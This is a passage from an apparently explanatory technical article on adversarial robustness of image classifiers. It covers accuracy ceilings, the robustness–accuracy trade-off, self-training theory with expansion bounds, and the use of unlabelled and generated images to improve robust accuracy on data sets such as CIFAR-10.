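|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | below 0.001% | 0.1% |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 11.5% |
| 0.5 | 15.9% | 27.4% |
| True value | 0% | 0% |

All the errors in the table come from the estimate, because the balls around 0 and 1 don't meet. A wide bump makes separate classes overlap, while a very narrow one leaves almost no probability for anything but the examples. Choosing the width is especially hard for CIFAR-10, where 50,000 training images must represent a distribution over 3,072 pixel values.

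On the actual CIFAR-10 training images, the pairing method gives an unavoidable robust error of zero for any radius below 0.106, or about 27/255. Yang and colleagues found that no two of these images from different classes are closer than 0.212, so an adversary with a radius below half that distance can't make any such pair identical. Zhang and Sun calculated an error of 32.5% at a radius of only 2/255. Zero may be too optimistic for new images, since classes can look separated in a sample when they are not separated in the whole distribution. But most of the 32.5% must come from assumptions about images that are not in the data set.

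Networks under attack also score well above the 67.49% ceiling for CIFAR-10. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) reports 82.62% accuracy at a radius of 2/255 for a network trained on perturbations of several sizes. The most robust network on RobustBench scores 75.28% at 8/255, a limit that also allows every perturbation within 2/255. If the ceiling is correct, the attacks on the first network must have missed successful perturbations for at least 15% of images.

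Zhang and Sun argue that image classes can overlap. They point out that taking and compressing a photograph loses information, and that annotators disagreed about more than a third of the CIFAR-10 images they relabelled. This shows that people find some labels uncertain, but the resulting Bayes error does not limit a classifier's accuracy on the data set's own labels. Zhang and Sun estimate a Bayes error between 3.1% and 5.2% for FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10, while the best ordinary network in Bunzel's comparison has an error rate of only 0.5% on CIFAR-10.

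A stricter requirement is that a classifier must match the label of every example that could occur in the ball. If a point sometimes has the label 7 and sometimes 1, no fixed output can match both. In the Moons dataset, both classes have some probability everywhere, so certified accuracy falls from 84.24% to practically zero as the number of test examples grows. The problem arises because the labels are random draws, and it disappears if Y(x) is defined as the most probable class, since each point then has only one label.

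### Why the probabilistic ceiling is higher

Zhang and Sun show in *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (2024) that classes can be much closer together under probabilistic robustness, which allows the prediction to change on a fraction κ of an input's noisy copies.

Suppose f outputs 7 on at least 90% of the ball around one image and 1 on at least 90% of the ball around another. Where the balls overlap, each point must be an exception for at least one of the two images. Each image allows exceptions in only 10% of its ball, so the overlap can be at most 20% of a ball. If the distance is the largest change to any of n pixel values, the images must then be at least

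2r(1 − (2κ)^(1/n))

apart, instead of 2r. With κ = 0.1 and two values, this is 55% of 2r. With the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image, it is about 0.05% of 2r. Two boxes with thousands of dimensions hardly overlap after even a tiny shift in every dimension.

For the two image data sets, Zhang and Sun therefore calculate a ceiling close to that for clean accuracy and more than 27 percentage points above that for worst-case robustness. For Moons, where each input has only two values, all three ceilings are within 7 points of each other.

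They also prove that the best classifier for this purpose gives each input the most common prediction in its ball, much as randomized smoothing does. Voting over 100 noisy copies improved all 12 networks they tested. On CIFAR-10, it raised the accuracy of a network trained with ordinary data augmentation from 76.07% to 81.38%. A network trained specifically for probabilistic robustness was already within about 0.2 points of the calculated ceiling, and voting raised its accuracy from 90.63% to 90.77%.

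This ceiling uses the same flawed formula with a smaller radius. For images, the radius is so small that applying it twice makes little difference, but the ceiling still depends on the estimated distribution.

Tolerating a few failures can also make a large difference when the data's distribution is known. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) compares the best linear classifiers for two normal distributions in d dimensions. The accuracy lost to robustness shrinks in proportion to 1/√d if the classifier may fail on a fixed, positive share of the perturbations, however small, but it doesn't vanish if the classifier may not fail on any. The loss shrinks in the first case because, in many dimensions, a random perturbation moves the input very little in the one direction that affects a linear classifier's decision.

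### Small errors within reach of most inputs

All the limits so far arise because an adversary can make inputs from different classes identical. Diochnos and colleagues prove a different kind of limit, which applies even when every point has one certain label. Their inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and the adversary can flip bits. If a classifier is wrong on 1% of strings, the adversary can make it wrong on half of all strings by flipping about 1.17√n bits, and on 99% by flipping about 2.34√n.

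The proof uses an isoperimetric inequality, a result about which sets of a given size have the fewest neighbours. The set of strings within k flips of one that f misclassifies is smallest when the misclassified strings form a Hamming ball, which contains all strings within some number of flips of a centre. We can choose the string of all 1s as the centre, so that f misclassifies exactly the strings with the most 1s.

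The number of 1s in a random string is approximately normal, with an average of n/2 and a standard deviation of √n/2. In the top 1% of strings, the number of 1s is at least 2.33 standard deviations above average, or n/2 + 1.16√n. If these strings are the error region, about 1.16√n flips are enough to reach it from any string with at least the average number of 1s, which is half of all strings. Any other error region of the same size would be at least as easy to reach.

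For 784 bits, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, this is about 33 flips, or 4% of the bits. For a million bits, it is about 1,170 flips, or 0.1%. Reducing the classifier's error rate a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, raises the number of flips only from 1.16√n to 1.86√n.

The limit holds under error-region scoring because f is wrong about the new string itself, and a perfect classifier escapes it.

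The true labels are also unstable at this radius. If two classes each contain at least 1% of the strings, applying the same inequality to a class instead of an error region shows that at least half of all strings are within about 1.17√n flips of a string with a different true label. The worst-case slack is therefore at least 0.50, so the bound α − δ_r − ε_r guarantees little even for a very accurate classifier.

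Diochnos and colleagues say that their limits, and similar ones for other simple distributions, do not cover the distributions that produce images or voices. Nearly every random string of pixels looks like static. Real images occupy a tiny part of the space and may form groups that are far apart. Suppose 1% of inputs belong to one such group and f misclassifies only inputs close to that group. To cause an error on any other input, an adversary would have to move it close to the group, which could take a number of flips proportional to n instead of √n.

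*Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) combines this kind of geometry with optimal transport and derives limits from the distribution of each class. Applying such a result to photographs would still require knowing how the photographs in each class are distributed.

### Must stability cost clean accuracy?

A limit on robust accuracy doesn't by itself create a trade-off with accuracy on unperturbed data. In the example with two normal distributions, the same classifier was best with and without an attack. But Bhagoji and colleagues show that the best classifiers for the two cases can differ when the bound on the adversary's perturbation applies to each feature separately.

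Suppose one strong feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Each of 100 weak features averages +0.2 and −0.2, with a standard deviation of 1. The features vary independently. An adversary who can change each feature by up to 0.2 can cancel the average difference in every weak feature, but only a fifth of it in the strong one.

| Best classifier for | Features used | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
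|---|---|---|---|
| Clean inputs | All 101 | 99.8% | 87.1% |
| Attacked inputs | Only the strong one | 97.7% | 94.5% |

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, use a similar construction to prove that the conflict can be much worse. The label is +1 or −1. Suppose the first feature equals the label in 95% of cases and has the opposite sign in the rest, while each of 10,000 weak features has a mean of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that predicts the sign of the weak features' average is right 99.9% of the time. But an adversary who may change each feature by 0.06 can shift the weak features' means to those of the other class, and this classifier is then wrong 99.9% of the time. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack.

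No combination of features avoids the conflict. After the attack, an input with the label +1 and a correct first feature looks exactly like a clean input with the label −1 and a misleading first feature, so a classifier that gets the attacked input right must get the clean one wrong. Inputs with a misleading first feature make up only 5% of clean data, so a classifier can misclassify a fifth of them and still have a clean accuracy of 99%. It then correctly classifies at most a fifth of the attacked inputs that had a correct first feature, and its robust accuracy is at most 0.95 × 0.20 = 19%. In general, robust accuracy here is at most 19 times the clean error rate.

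The conflict arises only if the adversary can reverse the features that provide the last few points of accuracy. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) still lists this among the main explanations for the trade-off, along with the related finding that networks use features that predict the label well but are easy to change.

It is less clear that the perturbation keeps the label. If Y(x) is the most probable class, reversing 10,000 weak features changes Y(x) for nearly every input, as Liu also notes about a similar example, so the slack is close to 1. If Y(x) is instead the label people see, and they notice only the first feature, the perturbation never changes Y(x). But Y then agrees with the data set's labels only 95% of the time, and a classifier can beat that score only by disagreeing with people. Under either definition, a classifier equal to Y is right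 about every image, clean or perturbed. The conflict appears when we score predictions against labels that the perturbation has made misleading, or that people couldn't see in the first place.

Yang and colleagues disputed the claim that a trade-off between accuracy and robustness is unavoidable. They showed that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier exists whenever the classes are r-separated. This result is consistent with the construction of Tsipras and colleagues, in which the classes overlap. The disagreement is about which assumption fits real images. Because standard image data sets are separated at the usual perturbation radii, Yang and colleagues attributed the trade-off to training methods, which either don't make networks smooth enough around the data or produce networks that don't generalise well to new images.

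Frank shows that if two classes are more than 2r apart, minimising a suitable loss under attack leads to a robust error of zero. But this result assumes that training can use the whole distribution and choose any classifier, whereas real training has a limited number of images.

### Correct labels but too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020) show in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* that training on perturbed examples can raise error on unperturbed examples, even if every label is correct and a perfect classifier exists. They prove this for linear regression, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of features. A small classification example shows how it happens.

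Suppose the true class is the sign of feature a, and features b and c are irrelevant. The only training example has (a, b, c) = (1, 1, 0) and the label +1. Many weights fit this example, so the program chooses the smallest ones, which give the score

½a + ½b.

Now we add the same amount to b and c, which can never change the true class. The perturbed example is (1, 2, 1), still with the label +1. The smallest weights that fit both examples give the score

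⅔a + ⅓b − ⅓c.

The new classifier is perfectly stable, because adding the same amount to b and c leaves its score unchanged. But it does this by giving weight to c, which the original classifier ignored. If the features are independent and normally distributed around zero, with a variance of 1 for a and b and 10 for c, the error on clean data rises from 25% to about 33%.

The harm comes from having too little data. Three sufficiently different examples would determine the weights exactly, and the program would learn to use only a. The harm also depends on how the program chooses among classifiers that fit the data. As this explanation predicts, Raghunathan and colleagues found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training on CIFAR-10 narrowed as they used more labelled images.

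### How large is the gap now?

Bunzel compared the clean accuracy of robust networks from RobustBench with that of ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. The last column includes only exact matches:

| Data set and permitted change | Average loss of clean accuracy, all matches | Exact matches only |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Euclidean distance 0.5 | 3.5 points | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, each value by 8/255 | 7.6 points | 7.9 points |
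| ImageNet, each value by 4/255 | 8.5 points | 8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, each value by 8/255 | 17.5 points | 14.0 points |

Of the 184 robust networks with an ordinary counterpart, only two had higher clean accuracy than that counterpart, each by about 0.4 points. The comparison is rough because the networks also differ in their training data and settings. Some robust networks had extra training data, so robust training alone could reduce clean accuracy by more than the table shows.

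CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 both have 50,000 training images of the same size, but CIFAR-100 has only 500 per class, compared with 5,000 in CIFAR-10. The larger loss on CIFAR-100 would fit the explanation that too few examples cause much of the trade-off, but it is not strong evidence, because similar classes such as maple and oak trees may also be closer together.

The loss also depends on how much robustness the training aims for. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* reports results for two networks trained on a mixture of clean images and perturbations of different sizes. Here is what happened when the training used a larger share of clean images:

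| Network on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at radius 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 92.08% → 92.77% | 43.45% → 44.85% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 94.19% → 94.56% | 48.27% → 46.63% |

The smaller network improved in both clean accuracy and robustness, while the larger one gained clean accuracy but lost robustness. The smaller network's clean accuracy of 92.77% is 0.25 points below the baseline that Bunzel uses for ResNet-18 and 2.1 points below the ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench. Its accuracy under attack is about 30 points below that of the best network on RobustBench, so the loss of clean accuracy can be small when robustness is modest.

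## Can label-preserving perturbations raise accuracy without new labels?

Measuring instability takes no labels, so a training program can use unlabelled images to reduce it. If a perturbation keeps the true label but changes the prediction, at least one of the two predictions is wrong. Training the classifier to give both images the same class may correct the mistake or make both predictions wrong, because the training program has no label to show which prediction, if either, was right. A classifier that outputs 3 for every image has no instability, but it misclassifies every image whose true label isn't 3.

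Some information about the labels therefore has to come from elsewhere. In self-training, a first classifier (the teacher) learns from labelled images and then labels a larger, unlabelled set. A second classifier (the student) learns from these pseudolabels, some of which are wrong. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, prove that a student also trained for stability can still be more accurate than its teacher, under two conditions on the data.

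### Expansion and separation

Let B(x) be the set of permitted perturbations of x. B(x) can be a ball of radius r around x, or a larger set that also covers altered copies of x, such as shifted images. Two inputs are neighbours if their sets overlap. If the sets are balls, neighbours are at most 2r apart.

The first condition is expansion, which says that small sets of inputs have much larger neighbourhoods within their class. Let P_i be the distribution of class i and N(V) the set of all neighbours of inputs in V. The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if, for every class i and every set V with P_i(V) ≤ a,

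P_i(N(V)) ≥ min{c·P_i(V), 1}.

With c = 7, for example, any 1% of the 7s has neighbours that make up at least 7% of the 7s.

The second condition, separation, requires that at most a share μ of inputs have a permitted perturbation with a different true label. The value μ is an upper limit on the worst-case slack ε_r.

### The bound

Let Err(G) be the error rate of a classifier G on clean inputs, and G_pl the teacher. The student Ĝ is the classifier that minimises

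(c + 1)/(c − 1) · L(G, G_pl) + 2c/(c − 1) · R(G) − Err(G_pl),

where L is the share of inputs on which G disagrees with the teacher, and R is the worst-case instability of G. The last term is the same for every G, so the program doesn't need to know it. The theorem states that

Err(Ĝ) ≤ 2/(c − 1) · Err(G_pl) + 2c/(c − 1) · μ.

The teacher must misclassify less than a third of each class, and sets up to the size of its mistakes must expand by a factor c of more than 3. If ā is the teacher's highest error rate in any class, the theorem also caps c at 1/ā, because a set that makes up a fraction ā of a class can't expand beyond the whole class.

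If the teacher mislabels 10% of the images of each digit, c is 7 and μ is 0.01, the error bound is 0.033 + 0.023, or about 0.057. Accuracy therefore rises from 90% to at least 94.3% without new labels.

The proof uses a lemma that the error of any classifier G is at most the value of the minimised expression at G. The student minimises this expression, so its value is no higher than the value for the true label function Y. Y disagrees with the teacher on exactly the inputs the teacher gets wrong, and it is unstable on at most a share μ of inputs. Substituting the teacher's error and μ into the expression gives the theorem. The comparison with Y assumes that the student could represent Y and that training finds the minimum, which real training does only approximately.

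The lemma also applies to suboptimal students. If a student disagrees with the same teacher on 10% of inputs and has a worst-case instability of 2%, its error is at most 0.133 + 0.047 − 0.10 = 0.08. Its clean accuracy is therefore at least 0.92, and subtracting the instability gives a robust accuracy of at least 0.90.

### Why a stable student corrects its teacher

Suppose the only classes are 7 and 1, and the teacher labels 100 out of 1,000 examples of 7 as 1. Let c be 7, with no slack, and consider a student that is perfectly stable but repeats 40 of the 100 mistakes.

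By expansion, the neighbourhood of these 40 images contains at least 280 of the 7s. The teacher got at most 100 of those wrong, so at least 180 have the correct pseudolabel. Each of the 180 shares a perturbed image with one of the 40. A stable student gives both originals the same class as the shared image, so it labels all 180 as 1s too. It therefore disagrees with the teacher on these 180 images and on the 60 mistakes it corrected, 240 in total. A student that labels every 7 correctly disagrees on only 100, so it fits the pseudolabels better than the student that repeated some of the teacher's mistakes.

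In general, a stable student that repeats v of the mistakes disagrees with the teacher on at least (100 − v) + (7v − 100) = 6v images. This exceeds 100 once v reaches 17, so the best student repeats at most 16 mistakes. It can't make more new mistakes than it repeats without disagreeing on more than 100 images, so it makes at most 32 errors in 1,000, or 3.2%. The theorem gives a bound of 3.3%.

A student could also copy all 100 mistakes, but with c = 7 it would then have to be unstable on at least 86 of the images, which the training program penalises.

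### What slack costs

The bound has slack because Y itself is unstable wherever a perturbation changes the true label. The program penalises this instability, so a classifier that is wrong near a class boundary but more stable than Y can score better.

The factor 2c/(c − 1) is always between 2 and 3, so each point of slack costs more than two points of guaranteed accuracy. The bound promises an improvement over the teacher only if

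μ < Err(G_pl) · (c − 3)/(2c).

For the teacher with a 10% error rate and c = 7, the slack must be below 2.9%. However large c is, the slack must be less than half the teacher's error rate. That error rate must be below a third, so the theorem cannot guarantee any improvement when the slack is one sixth or more. On MNIST at a radius of 0.3, a person with an image editor changed the label of 26% of digits, so the theorem does not guarantee any improvement there.

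Larger perturbations connect more inputs, which increases c. Wei, Shen and colleagues suggest that this is why strong data augmentation (training on heavily altered copies) helps in practice. But larger perturbations also change more labels, so beyond some point the slack outweighs the gain from a larger c.

### When expansion fails

Suppose the teacher's 100 mistakes are all barred 7s, and no permitted perturbations can make a barred 7 and a plain 7 look alike. The barred 7s have no neighbours outside their own group, so this set doesn't expand. A student can label them all as 1s, agree with the teacher everywhere and be perfectly stable under the permitted perturbations. More unlabelled images would help only if they included intermediate forms, such as 7s with a faint or broken bar.

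A tester could instead allow a perturbation that erases horizontal strokes, which would connect barred and plain 7s. But this perturbation could also erase the top of a 7 and leave a 1, so both expansion and slack would increase.

If expansion is strong enough, the teacher is unnecessary. Wei, Shen and colleagues also consider a classifier that minimises instability without pseudolabels but must predict every class often enough, which rules out the constant classifier. If every set of up to half a class at least doubles and the slack is small relative to the smallest class, the error is at most 2μ once someone has identified which of the classifier's groups is which class, for example which contains the 7s and which the 1s.

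### Does expansion hold on real data?

Expansion is a property of the whole distribution, so counting neighbours in a data set doesn't test it. Suppose a class has a normal distribution over 3,072 values, each with a standard deviation of 1/√3072. With r = 0.027, every set of up to 16% of the class expands about sixfold. But two typical examples are about 1.4 apart, and neighbours can be at most 0.054 apart, so a sample of any realistic size would contain no neighbours.

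The same geometry lets an adversary reach a small set of errors from most inputs. It helps self-training, because a classifier can't be stable while many correctly classified inputs are next to its mistakes.

Wei, Shen and colleagues got around the shortage of neighbours by using BigGAN, an image generator that can produce intermediate images. They trained a network to sort BigGAN's pictures into ten classes, and it misclassified 6.26% of them. For 2,000 pictures, they then searched for a similar picture of the same class that the network misclassified, and found one for 20%. The set of mistakes therefore expands by a factor of about 3.2, just over the required 3. The search tested only the set as a whole, but the theorem needs its subsets to expand too. If every subset of the mistakes in every class expanded this much and there were no slack, the theorem would guarantee an error of at most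 5.7%. The student had an error of 4.31% and correctly classified 67% of the misclassified pictures that the search had found. It did better on those closest to their originals, as the theory predicts.

They also tested self-training on a different kind of image from those the teacher was trained on. MNIST-M, for instance, shows MNIST digits on coloured backgrounds, and GTSRB contains photographs of traffic signs.

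| Labelled data → unlabelled data | Teacher | Pseudolabels only | Pseudolabels and stability | Stability without pseudolabels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.3% | 60.7% | 79.8% | 28.9% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 85.4% | 92.3% | 97.6% | 83.2% |
| Synthetic signs → GTSRB | 77.8% | 85.7% | 90.5% | 42.8% |
| STL-10 → CIFAR-10 | 58.7% | 62.0% | 62.3% | 67.6% |

Stability raised accuracy well above the teacher's in three of these four cases, but only when combined with pseudolabels. The classifiers in the last column still learned from the labelled data and were also rewarded for confident predictions on the unlabelled images, but they did worse than the teacher in five of the six pairs of data sets tested. The figures are somewhat optimistic, because the team used labelled images of the new kind to choose training settings and to report the best accuracy reached during training.

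The theorem requires stability under every permitted perturbation, which few networks have. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, need only a student that gives most inputs the same class as most of their neighbours. In exchange, the data must still expand after one ignores a small share of the links between neighbours. Let e be the teacher's error rate within a class, d the student's disagreement with the teacher, and u the share of inputs on which the student is too unstable. Under some limits on d and u, the student's error is at most

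2e/(1 − 2e) · u + d + e(1 − 3c/2).

Here c measures how well sets of correctly labelled inputs connect to the incorrectly labelled ones. The triangle inequality alone would give d + e.

The test used film reviews. The teacher was a crude rule that labels a review positive if "incredible" appears more often than "horrible", negative if it appears less often, and gives no label if the counts are equal. The student was a linear classifier that used a language model's numerical summary of each review. A review's neighbours were its paraphrases. The bounds below come from a tighter version of the formula.

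| Reviews | Measured c | Teacher's error | Bound for the student | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.848 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.497 | 33% | 37% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the teacher's mistakes on negative reviews. On positive reviews, where expansion was weaker, it did slightly worse than the teacher, which the bound did not rule out. These bounds are estimates because nobody can check how much every set expands. Lang and colleagues checked only sets produced by classifiers they had trained, and other sets may expand less.

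The choice of student matters too. Lang and colleagues point out that a student that sees only word counts could put all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible". It would then reproduce the teacher exactly.

Later work has applied this theory to other data. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training of Multi-head Mask-RCNN Model* (2025) measured expansion on microscope images of cell nuclei and calculated an error bound of 0.32. The student's actual error was 0.17, below the teacher's. The paper calls the two figures reasonably close, although the bound is almost twice the error. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) warns that although discarding doubtful pseudolabels lowers the teacher's error on the remaining inputs, those inputs may then differ so much from the discarded ones that the theory's assumptions fail.

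Another line of theory studies the training process. *How does unlabeled data improve generalization in self-training?* (Zhang, 2022) proves that, for networks with one hidden layer, M unlabelled examples bring improvements of order 1/√M. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) analyses how a student model learns from a weaker model's labels by gradient descent, the usual step-by-step method of training networks.

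### Unlabelled images against adversaries

In 2019, two teams used unlabelled images to make networks more robust. Earlier theory had suggested that learning a robust classifier can take far more examples than learning an accurate one, and both teams asked whether the extra examples need labels.

In a simple model of the problem, two classes have normal distributions with means μ and −μ (here μ is a vector, not the slack). A linear classifier can estimate the direction of μ by averaging the examples after reversing the sign of those labelled −1. If a third of the pseudolabels are wrong, they cancel half of the right ones, so the average is shorter but still points in roughly the right direction. A linear classifier's predictions depend only on that direction. For this model, Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019) prove in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* that one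 labelled example is enough if there are about as many unlabelled examples as a fully labelled method would need labelled ones. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove a similar result in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, and *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) independently reached much the same conclusion.

For real images, Uesato and colleagues reduced the label-free stability term of TRADES on unlabelled images, and they also trained the network on pseudolabels under attack. Carmon and colleagues first trained an ordinary network to supply pseudolabels, then trained a robust one on all the images with the full TRADES loss. To measure what the missing labels cost, both teams hid labels that they actually had:

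| Study and data | Labelled images only | With unlabelled images added | With true labels for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato, CIFAR-10 (4,000 labelled, 32,000 unlabelled) | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| Uesato, SVHN (1,000 labelled, 60,000 unlabelled) | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| Carmon, SVHN (73,000 labelled, 531,000 unlabelled) | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

The figures are accuracies under attack, and the two studies used different attacks and radii. Uesato and colleagues state that their method achieved over 95% of the improvement that true labels would bring. Calculated from their own figures, the share is 94% for CIFAR-10 and 91% for SVHN. The higher percentages they report appear to be ratios of the final accuracies, which don't account for the network's accuracy without the extra images.

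Pseudolabels can help even when many of them are wrong. In Uesato's study, when the teacher mislabelled 48% of the images, the student's accuracy under attack was still 6.3 points higher than that of networks trained without unlabelled images. The team argues that the student mainly learns stability from the extra images, which it can do even when their labels are wrong.

Both teams then added images to the full CIFAR-10 training set from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from web searches. They used a network to select the images that looked most like CIFAR-10 classes. With 500,000 such images, Carmon and colleagues reached 62.5% accuracy under their strongest attack at a radius of 8/255, compared with 55.4% for TRADES. Clean accuracy was also higher, at 89.7% compared with 84.9%. Certified accuracy at 2/255 rose from 58.6% to 63.8%, so the benefit isn't just a result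 of weak attacks.

The gain was less clear in Uesato's study, which used a stronger attack. With 200,000 new images and a network of the same design as the TRADES one, accuracy rose only from 52.58% to 53.35%. It reached 56.30% with a much deeper network, but the team didn't report that network's accuracy without the new images. With 500,000 images, accuracy fell to 48.99%, probably because more of them showed something outside the ten classes.

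On clean images, Carmon's teacher was about 96.0% accurate, and its student was more than six points worse. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the attack changed at least 27% of the student's predictions, and with that much instability the lemma allows an error rate above 50%.

Slack may also be an obstacle. With a teacher error of 4%, the theorem can guarantee an improvement only if the slack is below 2%. In the human study by Bartoldson and colleagues, about 2.8% of CIFAR-10 test images seemed to change class under attacks of this size. If that figure is right, the theorem cannot guarantee a student better than this teacher, however large the expansion.

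### Generated images

Since 2021, most of the extra images have come from image generators. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) used generators trained only on the original training set, so it needed no new photographs or human labels. The method reached 66.10% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for perturbations of up to 8/255, about nine points above the previous best without outside data. Even unrealistic images, drawn at random from a normal distribution, could improve robustness. This fits Uesato's explanation that extra images mainly help the classifier learn stability.

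*Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* (2021) argues that generated images help if the classifier that labels them is accurate enough, the generator rarely produces images that fool this classifier, and the generator produces realistic images often enough. The first two conditions limit the number of wrong labels.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised robust accuracy further by using a newer diffusion model, a generator that turns random noise into an image step by step. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, they reached 70.69% on CIFAR-10 and went from about 34.6% to 42.67% on CIFAR-100. *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models* (2023) reports that, for their set of one million images, they generated five million and kept the fifth that a trained network classified most confidently. That paper used the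 same generated images for certified robustness and found that a mixture of 30% real and 70% generated images worked best in a preliminary test.

Besides supplying images, a diffusion model can help train a classifier through its internal signals, which are partly robust to attack. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) trains a classifier to match these signals. This consistently improved adversarial training on the data sets it tested.
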